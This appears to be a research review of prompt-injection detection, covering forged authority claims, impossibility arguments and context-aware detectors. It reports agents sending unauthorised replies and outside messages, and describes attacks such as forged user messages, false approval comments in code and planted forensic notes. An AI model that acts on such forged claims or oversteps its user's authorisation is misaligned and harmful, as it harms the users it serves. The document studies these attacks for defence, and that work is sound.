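Suppose an assistant that handles expenses receives two emails from a colleague, identical word for word, that ask for a travel refund and say the department head has approved it. The head did approve the first refund but has never heard of the second. A detector that reads only the email gets the same input both times, so it cannot flag the forged approval without also flagging the real one.

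Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use a refund email like this one to argue that "instructions hidden in data" is the wrong description of prompt injection. The second email is an attack because nobody approved the refund, and the email doesn't contain that fact. Many of the attacks missed in earlier tests did contain evidence in the text, such as a polite order to forward someone's notes. Better training data or a larger model could help a detector catch those attacks, but wouldn't help with the refund email.

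### The likelihood-ratio limit

Most forgeries aren't exact copies of an honest email, so a detector usually has something to go on. How much it has depends on the likelihood ratio of each text x,

L(x) = P(x | attack) / P(x | harmless),

which is how many times more often the text occurs among attacks than among harmless texts. If a detector flags x with probability f(x), then

FPR = Σ f(x) · P(x | harmless)

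TPR = Σ f(x) · P(x | attack) = Σ f(x) · L(x) · P(x | harmless).

Flagging text x therefore raises the TPR by L(x) times as much as it raises the FPR, so the TPR can never exceed the FPR multiplied by the largest ratio. The best possible detector flags the texts with the highest ratios first and works down until it reaches the allowed FPR. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If forgers imitated ordinary mail perfectly, every ratio would be 1 and the TPR would equal the FPR, which is no better than guessing.

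In an invented example, a detector can recognise override wording and claims of authority, but it can't tell a true claim of authority from a false one:

| Kind of text | Share of harmless texts | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override wording | 0.1% | 70% | 700 |
| Claim of authority | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Neither | 94.9% | 0% | 0 |

At 1% FPR, the detector should first flag everything with override wording, which catches 70% of attacks and uses 0.1 percentage points of the allowed FPR. The remaining 0.9 points are enough to flag 18% of the claims of authority (0.9 / 5). This catches 18% of the attacks that use such claims and adds 5.4 points to the TPR, so the best possible TPR is 75.4%.

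Now suppose all attackers switch to claims of authority. Override wording no longer indicates an attack, so the detector should use its whole false-positive allowance on texts with such claims. It can flag only a fifth of them, so its best TPR is 20%. Its AUROC would still be 0.975, because it ranks every attack above the 95% of harmless texts without a claim and ties it with the other 5%.

An operator could catch every attack by flagging all the claims, but this would also flag 5% of harmless texts. If one text in 10,000 is an attack, only about one in 500 flagged texts would be an attack.

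These results depend on the assumption that false claims look just like true ones. Suppose instead that every attack made a claim about what an AI assistant is allowed to do, and only one harmless text in a thousand did. The detector could then catch every attack at 0.1% FPR, at least until attackers changed their claims. Real forgeries may well differ from harmless texts in ways like this. The text-only check that Zhang and colleagues ran flagged 66.3% of false statements about the current state of things, but a check that flagged true statements just as often could get the same score. The limit for a particular inbox depends on how often honest senders write the kind of thing that attackers write, which the operator would have to measure.

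### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built a test around claims of authority. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of professional emails to a user whose assistant can send replies. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause falsely claims the assistant already has permission to act, for instance because of a company policy or a manager's approval. In the other, a neutral clause says a reply from the assistant would be fine.

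The prompt for writing the pairs ruled out several shortcuts. Both emails had to mention the assistant and be within 15 words of each other in length, and the false claims could not contain override wording or a command to the assistant. The pairs cover eight kinds of claims and fifteen categories of emails, such as invoices, recruiting and contract review.

The researchers then paired each email with two user requests. In the restrictive one, the user asks the assistant only to read, for example to summarise pending legal mail. In the permissive one, the user also asks it to reply where someone needs a confirmation.

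Two detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, first scored all 8,400 emails without access to the user's request. The AUROC for ranking false claims above neutral clauses was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2. With this many emails, luck alone would rarely move an AUROC more than 0.02 from 0.5, so both detectors responded slightly to the difference. Prompt Guard responded in the wrong direction, scoring a random neutral email above a random false claim about 57% of the time.

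Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current classifiers can't detect this kind of manipulation, because detecting it requires comparing the email with what the user has authorised. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from the AUROCs.

By the paper's standard, the assistant should never send a reply under the restrictive request and should nearly always send one under the permissive request, whichever clause the email contains. If a tester labelled each combination of email and request by whether sending is right, every email would appear once with each label. Any detector that saw only the emails would then necessarily have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however well it interpreted them.

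The experiment measured whether the detectors score false claims of permission above neutral invitations to reply. The text alone is enough for this, since the clauses are worded differently, and a classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to separate them. The low AUROCs suggest that these two detectors don't treat a claim of permission as a sign of attack. That may be sensible, because a detector that did would also flag legitimate emails that mention a real approval. The dataset contains no true claims of permission, so the experiment couldn't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

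The neutral emails are also doubtful examples of harmless text. They invite the assistant to reply, and if the user asked only for a summary, that reply is just as unauthorised as one prompted by a false claim. When the language model wrote the pairs, it matched each neutral email with a request that allowed replies and each false claim with one that didn't. The labels therefore depended partly on requests that the detectors never saw.

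So the paired emails show that a detector needs context, which some newer detectors receive, but not that the Prompt Guard models are badly made. The near-zero scores in *Confidently Wrong* are better evidence of a fault in Prompt Guard 2, because there the injected order was in the text itself.

### What agents did with the same emails

An agent sees the user's request as well as the email, so it has what it needs to get these cases right. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with training to resist injections. The table shows how often each one sent a reply:

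| Model | Restrictive request, neutral clause | Restrictive request, false claim | Permissive request, neutral clause | Permissive request, false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Under the restrictive request, the false claim raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only 4.2 points for Llama and 3.1 points for SecAlign. Most of the unauthorised replies from both models did not depend on the false claim. SecAlign sent them much more often, and its rate also varied less with the user's request. With neutral emails, changing the request moved SecAlign's rate by 14.6 points, compared with 47.5 for Llama.

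The researchers offer two possible explanations. SecAlign may have been trained to resist only recognisable injection patterns, or it may have been trained for a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action. That setting conflicts with their system prompt, which lets the assistant act when appropriate.

The system prompt probably raised the rates for both models. It told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, and to judge what is appropriate by the user's instructions, policies it was certain about and common communication norms. Confirming receipt of a document arguably fits those norms, so counting every such reply as a violation is stricter than the instructions.

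A second test used 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject competition. The user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither Llama nor SecAlign sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Training a model not to act on injected text may therefore make it worse at reporting that text. But Llama may simply give warnings more readily, which can't be ruled out without a false-alarm rate for each model.

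Stronger agents resisted the original emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 0.67% of a sample of 150 when the user's request was restrictive. The researchers then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails in response to feedback, in three runs of up to 15 attempts each, and the attack success rate rose to 96.7%. The most common successful approach was to forge an earlier message from the user. The same emails, unchanged, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. All these models now have successors, which may do better. But Claude could see the user's real request throughout, so seeing the request doesn't protect an agent that can't tell which words the user wrote.

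### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the missing context using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor would break the norms of medicine by passing the same facts to the patient's employer.

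Each norm has five parameters. The two researchers apply them to an agent's actions by treating an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects:

| Parameter | Question about the action | In the refund email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Who made the request? | The colleague, or someone using the colleague's name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
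| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The department that pays |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment of a certain sum |
| Transmission principle | On what authority may it happen? | The department head's approval |

In this framework, an attack supplies a false value for one of the parameters, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. This describes a forged sender or a false approval well, but it fits the classic order to ignore earlier instructions less well. The paper counts such an order as a false claim of authorisation, though the order needn't contain any claim.

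The framework also covers failures in which nobody makes a false statement. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and for a message to someone outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6 times, GPT-5.4 34 times and GPT-5.2 65 times. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent 12 and the other two sent none. The colleague may be honest in these scenarios, so a detector that reads only the text has no deception to find.

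An agent's past exchanges with a sender also affect whether it carries out a request. In 300 scenarios where a user had delegated a type of work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond that work. The rate was 7.0% when the agent had already seen one to ten legitimate requests from the same sender. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. The requests that went beyond the delegated work were the same with and without this history.

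### The impossibility argument

From this framework Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context, such as who asked for it and who approved it.
2. An attacker can write text that asserts any of these facts.
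3. When the agent has to decide, it can't tell a false assertion from a true one.
4. Sometimes the assertion is true, and the agent ought to act on it.

A policy of acting on the assertion therefore lets the attack through, and a policy of refusing blocks the honest request.

Even when the agent knows who is asking and on what authority, it must still judge whether the action is a good idea. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could invent the same reason. The researchers tried to test such appeals separately and reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. They treat the figure as illustrative because the attacking model often broke its instructions and claimed that the user had agreed.

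An appendix turns the argument into a theorem. Take two states of the world in which the agent observes exactly the same things. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is wrong. If the agent acts with probability p on what it observes, then

P(act | attack) + P(refuse | appropriate) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more. This is the same situation as the pair of refund emails, with an agent in place of the detector. The proof is sound and takes only three lines, because the result follows directly from the assumption that the observations are identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that such pairs exist in every deployment.

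The theorem also doesn't specify how often such pairs occur, which determines how much harm the trade-off does. If honest requests almost never rest on an approval that the agent can't check, refusing every request that does will do little harm. In the example with claims of authority, the harm was large because 5% of harmless texts contained such a claim.

The premise that the agent should sometimes act on an unchecked assertion depends on rules the deployer can choose. A company can decide that an email never authorises a payment and that only approvals recorded in its finance system count. The assistant then refuses both refund emails and is right both times, because the honest colleague can get the approval recorded. This makes the assistant less useful to people who work by email, as the argument implies, but that loss may be small compared with the loss from paying forged claims.

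The paired emails follow a rule of this kind. When the user has asked only for a summary, the assistant is expected never to send a reply, and it can comply without knowing whether the claim of permission is true. So the high send rates in that experiment are mistakes that a better agent could avoid, not examples of the impossibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly avoided them with the original emails.

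### Checking a claim against records

The agent may still have some way to tell true assertions from false ones. If the system can look up the department head's approval, the two refund emails no longer produce the same observations, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and mention cryptographic proof of who sent a message, asking the user, and comparing claims with outside records. But they argue that attackers can invent an unlimited range of situations, while each kind of check covers only some of them.

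Partial coverage can still help a great deal. Take the earlier example in which every attack makes a false claim of authority and 5% of harmless texts make a true one. Suppose that the records confirm some of the true claims and none of the false ones, and that the detector flags only unconfirmed claims:

| True claims that the records confirm | Harmless texts with an unconfirmed claim | Best TPR at 1% FPR |
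| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 1% | 100% |

Once the records confirm four in five true claims, the detector can flag every unconfirmed one and stay within 1% FPR.

It's hard to make sure that records never confirm a false claim. The system has to match the person, the sum and the purpose, because otherwise an attacker can point to a real approval for something else. The attacker also must not be able to write to the records. Proof of the sender's identity doesn't show that the claim is true, since a real colleague can lie about an approval. Some claims, such as that a client is about to leave, can't be checked against any record.

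Evidence from code review suggests that language models use the checks available to them. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reintroduced 150 known security flaws by reversing their fixes. They submitted each change to review agents under 15 different false descriptions. The agents could read the change and search the rest of the code. For the main test, they kept about 1,000 of the 2,250 combinations of change and description, those that had fooled at least one of two cheaper models.

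The agents often caught descriptions that the change itself contradicted, such as one that mentioned new tests when there were none. Descriptions that appealed to something outside the code fooled them most often. When the description said that someone had already approved the change, or that compatibility with other software required it, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. GLM-5, one of the better agents, also did worst on claims of prior approval. Of the changes that got past it with such a claim, it rejected more than 80% when the same code came with a different description.

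The selection of cases probably makes the difference between descriptions look smaller than it is, because for descriptions that seldom work, it kept only the unusual cases where they did. The benchmark also contains no harmless changes, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Whether a claim can be checked is also only part of the explanation. When the description of a code change appealed to urgency, Grok Code Fast's rejection rate fell to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80% of such changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most changes under every description. They could do this without checking the description's claims because the flaw was in the code itself. The refund email has no comparable second source of evidence.

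### False statements planted in evidence

This problem is extreme for investigators who use language models to examine a seized phone or laptop, because the suspect may have written much of what the model reads. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false claims that a suspect plants for the reader to believe, such as a doctored location in a photo's metadata, from instructions planted for the reader to follow. It reserves the word "injection" for the instructions. Under the broader definition used here, a false claim is also a prompt injection if it gets the model to give the investigator a wrong answer.

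A false claim can get past a detector that would catch an instruction. DataSentinel, for example, raises an alarm only when a text stops a model from repeating a code word, and a false statement about a location contains nothing that would stop it. Catching the claim would require establishing that it is false. OpenAI has compared detecting such attacks to detecting lies.

The text doesn't always show whether it is a claim or an order. If a note says that someone has verified a file as irrelevant, a human examiner can treat that as a claim and look at the file, but a language model may take it as an order to skip the file. Breitinger and colleagues conclude that a defender can't tell from the content alone which countermeasure is needed.

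In their first experiment, a second source of evidence let a model detect a false note. The researchers put two photos of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note that labeled the animals as triceratopses. The note was written to look like the output of an image classifier. They asked a small local model, gemma-4-12b, whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. It answered no and cited the note. The forensic software had passed every file to the model as text, so the model couldn't view the photos. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photos.

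This demonstration used single runs, and viewing the images helped only one of the two models tried. The note also contained an order to disregard the earlier label, so the false claim alone may not have been enough to change the answer.

People have started planting text for models that judge content. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its Workers platform with text meant to manipulate its detection systems. Cloudflare describes the technique as hiding instructions in data, so the report isn't evidence that attackers now use plain false claims instead.

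False claims don't always work, either. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. Some versions had no comments, and others had comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. The comments changed detection rates by between −4.1 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

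The result is more convincing for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.6 missed one more flaw with the comments than without, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Llama 3.3 70B also missed one more overall, but its verdict changed on 23 programs, 12 in one direction and 11 in the other. Its margin of error is more than 9 points, so the comments could still have a real effect on it. Thornton also didn't measure false alarms, so a model that suspected every program would have appeared unaffected by the comments.

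The comments in that study were fixed in advance, which probably matters a great deal. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tailored false comments to the reasons each detector gave for its verdict. These comments overturned more than 90% of the correct verdicts of four flaw detectors built on small or older models, while a single fixed comment overturned 3% to 17%.

Telling the detectors to distrust comments substantially helped only one of the four. A separate model that removed any comment it couldn't confirm from the visible code worked best. It cut the attacks' success rate to below 3%, although the attackers didn't get to adapt their comments to this filter. Removing comments is safe here because the flaw is still visible in the code. But removing the unconfirmed approval from the refund email would leave only a request for money, so the assistant would have to turn down the honest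 colleague too.

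## Giving the detector the user's task

The user's request is one piece of context that the detector lacks but every agent system has. It can't show whether the department head approved a refund, but it does show whether the user asked the assistant to pay anyone. A detector that sees the request should be better at telling an instruction that helps with the task from one that hijacks it.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The tool returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". A detector that flags every instruction would block this advice, although it is what the user wanted. AlignSentinel therefore sorts inputs into three classes, judged against a higher-priority instruction that sets the task:

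- an input with a misaligned instruction, which tries to override the task
- an input with an aligned instruction, which is consistent with the task, like the grammar advice
- an input without any instruction that bears on the task

For indirect injection, the input is tool output and the higher-priority instruction is the user's request. For direct injection, the input is the user's message and the higher-priority instruction is the developer's system prompt.

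### From attention to a verdict

AlignSentinel runs a language model on the user's task and the input together and records how strongly each input token attends to each task token, in every layer and attention head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each pair of tokens yields a vector of 1,024 attention weights. A 300-token tool output and a 20-token task produce 6,000 such vectors.

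A classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the method has to average over the pairs. Its two variants do this at different points:

Avg-first: verdict = classify(mean of z_ij)

Enc-first: verdict = classify(mean of f(z_ij))

Here f is a small neural network that is trained with the classifier and learns what to extract from each pair before averaging. Suppose there are two pairs and one head, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for one text and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Avg-first gives 0.5 for both texts, so it can't distinguish them. If f keeps only the amount above 0.6, Enc-first gives 0.15 for the first text and 0 for the second. This should help when an injection is a small part of a long output.

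### What the error rates show

GPT-4o wrote the benchmark, which covers eight domains, from coding to shopping, with ten agents in each. An agent has about 200 examples of direct input and 400 of indirect input, and half of the indirect examples are attacks. Jia and colleagues trained a detector for each domain on eight of its agents and tested it on the other two. These are averages over the eight domains, with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model:

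| Detector | Sees the higher-priority instruction? | Direct: false alarms | Direct: attacks missed | Indirect: false alarms | Indirect: attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignSentinel, Enc-first | yes | under 1% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |
| DeBERTa trained on the same data | no | 13% | 17% | 1% | 5% |
| TaskTracker trained on the same data | yes | 18% | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Attention Tracker | yes | 1% | 80% | 9% | 15% |
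| Prompt Guard 2 | no | under 1% | 98% | 0% | 89% |

AlignSentinel is close to perfect, but the DeBERTa row is more useful for judging what the request adds, because that encoder reads only the tool output. On indirect injection, it made no errors in four of the eight domains and did much better overall than TaskTracker and Attention Tracker, which both have access to the request. A detector can therefore classify most of the indirect cases correctly without knowing the task. The paper's examples show why. For a user who wants coupons for shoes, the aligned tool output suggests trying the codes at checkout, while the misaligned one proposes a resale scam. Most readers could tell which is the attack without seeing the request.

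The direct half is a better test. In one example, the system prompt forbids code with infinite loops, and the user's message either repeats the ban or lifts it. Whether lifting it is an attack depends on the system prompt, which DeBERTa isn't given. DeBERTa makes far more errors here, as one would expect if the task matters. But AlignSentinel differs from DeBERTa in two ways, since it has access to the task and also uses attention instead of text. Separating the two effects would require training the same encoder as DeBERTa on the task and the input together, and the paper has no such comparison.

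Splitting the harmless inputs into two classes helped a little. When Jia and colleagues trained Avg-first with a single harmless class, its false-alarm rate on indirect input reached 4% in the worst domain, compared with 1% for the three-class version. They explain that aligned and misaligned instructions can share most of their wording, so a classifier learns more when the training labels separate aligned instructions from plain information.

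The reported error rates for Avg-first on indirect input are slightly inconsistent. The per-domain rates never exceed 1% for false alarms or missed attacks, but a separate summary gives averages of 2% and 4% for the same set-up. An average can't exceed its largest value, so one set of figures must be wrong, though both show low error rates.

The detectors performed fairly well on unfamiliar domains. Enc-first was trained on the language, messaging, social media and web domains and tested on the other four. It flagged at most 3% of harmless inputs and missed at most 1% of attacks with any of the three language models that supplied the attention weights. Avg-first flagged up to 8% of harmless inputs. However, the same generator produced the data for both groups of domains, so the groups are probably more alike than their topics suggest.

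IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, tests whether models follow the right instruction when two conflict. Enc-first made almost no errors on the tool-use part. On the rule-following part, which corresponds to direct injection, Enc-first missed 4% to 10% of the conflicting inputs and flagged up to 6% of the aligned ones, while Avg-first missed 10% to 16% of the conflicting inputs. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher error rates on this part to IHEval's system prompts, which may consist of a single rule, such as a ban on commas.

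When an attacker optimised the injected text against Avg-first, Avg-first missed between 5% and 8% of attacks, up from zero. The optimised attacks also worked less often on the undefended models, where the success rate fell from between 41% and 49% to between 17% and 20%. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the attacker had only 50 optimisation steps per text.

### Where attention-based detection stops

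AlignSentinel needs a language model's attention weights. Someone whose agent runs on a closed model could use a separate open model as the detector, but that model's attention wouldn't necessarily show how the agent responds.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found that this difference matters for Attention Tracker. They tested it on two open models from 2026, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template. The AUROC was 0.949 on Qwen3.6-35B for attacks that the model obeyed but 0.691 for those it didn't, and on Gemma-4-26B it fell from 0.887 to 0.636. Attention seems to reflect whether an injection is influencing the model being measured. That helps protect that model, but a stand-in might resist an attack that the agent obeys, and its attention would then give little warning. Gupta and Tembey did not test AlignSentinel, whose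 classifier uses all the attention heads and may behave differently. They also caution that results can depend strongly on the prompt template.

A more basic limit is the definition of an attack. An input counts as misaligned only if it contains an instruction. A false statement about where to send a backup contains no instruction, so these definitions treat it as purely informational tool output, which counts as harmless. More training data of the same kind would only teach the detector to pass such statements more reliably.

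### How much the request adds

A clean way to measure how much the user's request helps a detector is to remove the request and change nothing else. Rai (2026) did this in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, using a detector for systems that fetch documents to help a model answer. The detector is a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that reads the request and the retrieved text together. A larger model wrote the 5,233 training and test examples, and a second one from a different family checked the labels.

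| What the detector saw | Attacks caught (of 311) | Harmless texts flagged (of 342) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request and the text | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| The text only | 98.7% | 3.8% |
| The text with an unrelated request | 99.0% | 8.5% |

Giving the detector the user's true request added two detections and removed four false alarms. Even if no other verdicts on harmless texts changed, chance would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight, so this test gives no firm evidence of a benefit. An unrelated request had a clearer effect, causing 20 more false alarms than the true request, so the detector does use the request. Some of those alarms may be reasonable, because a how-to text is out of place in an answer to an unrelated question.

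Rai blanked out the user's request in the input to a detector that had always received one in training, which weakens the comparison. A fair comparison would use a second detector trained without the request.

Rai's other test uses 120 pairs of texts that share a sentence, which is ordinary documentation in one text and an attack in the other. Rai's detector classified both texts correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI v2, the best of the text-only detectors. Rai calls this the most direct evidence for using the request. But the text around the sentence also differs within each pair, and ProtectAI v2 could read it. A detector that judged only the shared sentence would give both texts the same label and get no pair right. Rai's detector was also trained on texts from the same generator, and Rai gives no score for these pairs with the request removed.

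On PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of passages that state false answers and give no instructions, the same detector caught 0.7% of 300 attacks, down from 14.3% before its training. The detector's input included every user's question, but the question doesn't show that an answer is false, and the detector had been trained to detect instructions.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, compared detectors trained with and without the request. Their detector, CAD, judges one sentence at a time. It turns the request and the tool output into a list of numbers, does so again with the sentence left out, and subtracts:

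effect of sentence j = φ(request, output) − φ(request, output without sentence j)

where φ is the encoder. A small classifier gets this difference along with the numbers for the sentence alone. The agent then reads the output without the sentences that CAD flagged.

On AgentDojo, dropping the request made little difference. On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, dropping it raised the success rate of fixed attacks from 3.5% to 7.9% and lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 36.7% to 28.3%. Dropping the surrounding sentences of the tool output instead lowered task completion to 16.7%, so they seem to matter more than the request.

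The effect on task completion is uncertain, though. When the researchers kept the request but raised CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, so that it removed fewer sentences, completion also fell, to 23.3%. Removing fewer sentences should not make harmless tasks harder, so differences of this size may be noise. The request's effect on fixed attacks seems more reliable. Against attackers who adapted to the detector, however, the version without the request let slightly fewer attacks succeed (7.5% versus 8.6%).

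### Task-aware judges and Sheltron

A prompted language model can use the request without any training. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, whose replayed tool outputs served earlier to compare fifteen detectors, also tested two such judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each judge read the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score is

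P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

taken from the model's probabilities for its first word. The same study also passed the request to Sheltron, the one dedicated detector in the comparison that could accept it. The table gives the share of injections caught at 1% FPR:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, with request | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge, with request | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
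| Sheltron, without request | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Sheltron, with request | 9.0% | 65.4% | 8.0% |
| Horizon-Labs, without request | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

On the two agent benchmarks, the judges caught 54% to 78% of injections. This is respectable for small general-purpose models from 2024. Llama can't have memorised the AgentDojo attacks, because its training data ends before the benchmark came out. But Horizon-Labs, a far smaller model that never sees the request, did better on both benchmarks. The Llama figure for AgentDojo is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determine the threshold. Neither judge ran without the request, so these numbers don't show how much seeing the request helped.

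Sheltron ran both ways, and its results appear to conflict. With the request, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. An invented pattern of scores for 100 injections shows how both can happen:

| | Without the request | With the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injections that score above all harmless texts | 20 | 9 |
| Share of harmless texts that each of the other injections outscores | 82.5% | 90% |
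| AUROC | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.86 | 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.91 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 20% | 9% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 20% | 100% |

In this example, adding the user's request moves most injections' scores above those of many ordinary harmless texts, which raises the AUROC. It also moves some harmless texts above 11 injections that had outscored every harmless text. Detection at 1% FPR falls because it depends on how injections compare with the highest-scoring harmless texts. Adding the request would therefore help an operator who can tolerate 10% false alarms but hurt one who needs 1%.

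One or two unusual harmless outputs could cause such a fall on AgentDojo, but the falls on τ-bench and BIPIA make that explanation less likely. At its default threshold, Sheltron also flagged 69.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs when given the request, compared with 4.4% without it. Its documentation doesn't describe giving it the request during screening, so it may not have been trained to use it. The result is a reason not to add context to a detector that wasn't trained to use it, but it doesn't show that the request is unhelpful to detectors in general.

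*From Detection to Decision* (2026) found a similar gap between the two measures. A language-model judge had the best AUROC of the methods tested, but no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at 1% FPR.

### What the judge is asked

*Passing the Test You Trained On* asks its judge models about actions and tasks, and tells them to answer "No" to ordinary requests between people. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of two groups of attacks involving code, but only 1% of attacks that change how the target model answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. Such attacks add no task, so "No" is a defensible answer to the judge's question as written. Sheltron, which works without a question, caught 87% of these attacks.

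The wording doesn't explain every miss. The judges caught at most 20% of injected requests for unrelated tasks, even though the user plainly hadn't asked for them. The study used only one prompt, a limitation stated in the paper, so part of the gap could come from the small models.

In a second comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, DRIFT's isolator was given the user's request and checked for instructions that conflicted with it. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the texts that push a goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that make false claims about the current situation or what a displayed value means. The study's text-only check wasn't given the request, but its broader question covered attempts to influence a decision. It flagged 99% of the texts that push a goal and 66% to 81% of those that make false claims.

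So the detector without the request caught far more of the false claims. Besides answering different questions, the two ran on different models, and the isolator had to remove the whole text for a catch to count. Nobody measured the check's false alarms. Still, the check's lead was much larger on false claims than on goals, as the difference between the questions would predict.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking whether the source of a text has the authority to decide the matter it tries to influence. In their refund example, the user tells the agent to take the amount from the platform's order record. A buyer's message that states a different amount is therefore an attack, whether it gives an order or just quotes a number. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer's message would be the right source, and a lie in it would be misinformation, not an injection.

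This question covers injections without any instruction, which AlignSentinel's classes leave out. It is also harder to answer, and the detector needs information about who wrote the text as well as the user's request. When two people checked the designed cases, they agreed 93% of the time on whether the attacker controlled the text and 98% on whether accepting it would do harm, but only 85% on whether the request settled the decision or named a record that did. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested a detector that uses the question. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide indirect evidence that models can apply it, since they cited the source the user had named in about 99% of the cases where they openly resisted a planted text.

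A judge can also look at what the agent is about to do. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor the task, the untrusted text and the agent's response, and tells it to treat any work beyond the task as a sign of injection. The monitor can flag an extra payment without recognising the text that caused it. It has less evidence when the response looks like a normal answer, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

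### Stronger judges

Tests with small judge models may understate how well this approach can work. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 on injections hidden in legal contracts. Contracts are a hard case because they consist largely of instructions, though these are addressed to the parties rather than to a machine. The judges are prompted to consider an instruction's target and its effect.

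On a paired version of AUROC, Opus scored 1.000 and Haiku 0.982, while the best dedicated detector scored 0.814. Haiku's one serious weakness was flagging 80% of a control set of harmless texts that address a machine. Having a frontier model recheck only the texts Haiku flagged cut these false alarms to zero without losing any detections, and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for every contract.

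These results reverse the ranking from the agent benchmarks, where dedicated detectors beat the judges. Here the judges are much stronger models and answer a more precise question, and the dedicated detectors had probably seen few contracts, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. The comparison also gives little evidence on whether seeing the user's request helps, because the judges' two questions are about the instruction itself. Someone protecting an agent would learn more from a similar test on tool outputs, with and without the request.

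### Choosing the context and testing whether it helps

The attacks to be caught determine what the detector has to see and what it should be asked:

| What the attack does | Context needed | Question for the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds an action | The user's request | Does the text try to cause an action beyond the request? |
| Changes the answer | The user's request | Does the text try to change the content or form of the answer? |
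| Supplies a false rule, value or state | The request, the author of the text, and the source that settles the matter | May this author settle this decision? |
| Causes a visible deviation by any means | The request and the agent's proposed action | Does the action go beyond the request? |

All context given to the detector must come from channels an attacker can't write to. The forged user messages that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the paired-email study would also fool a detector if the system passed them to it as part of the user's request.

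The test texts should make the request necessary. A simple way is to cross two requests with two texts:

| | Document directs the reader to send the report | Document directs the reader to delete old drafts |
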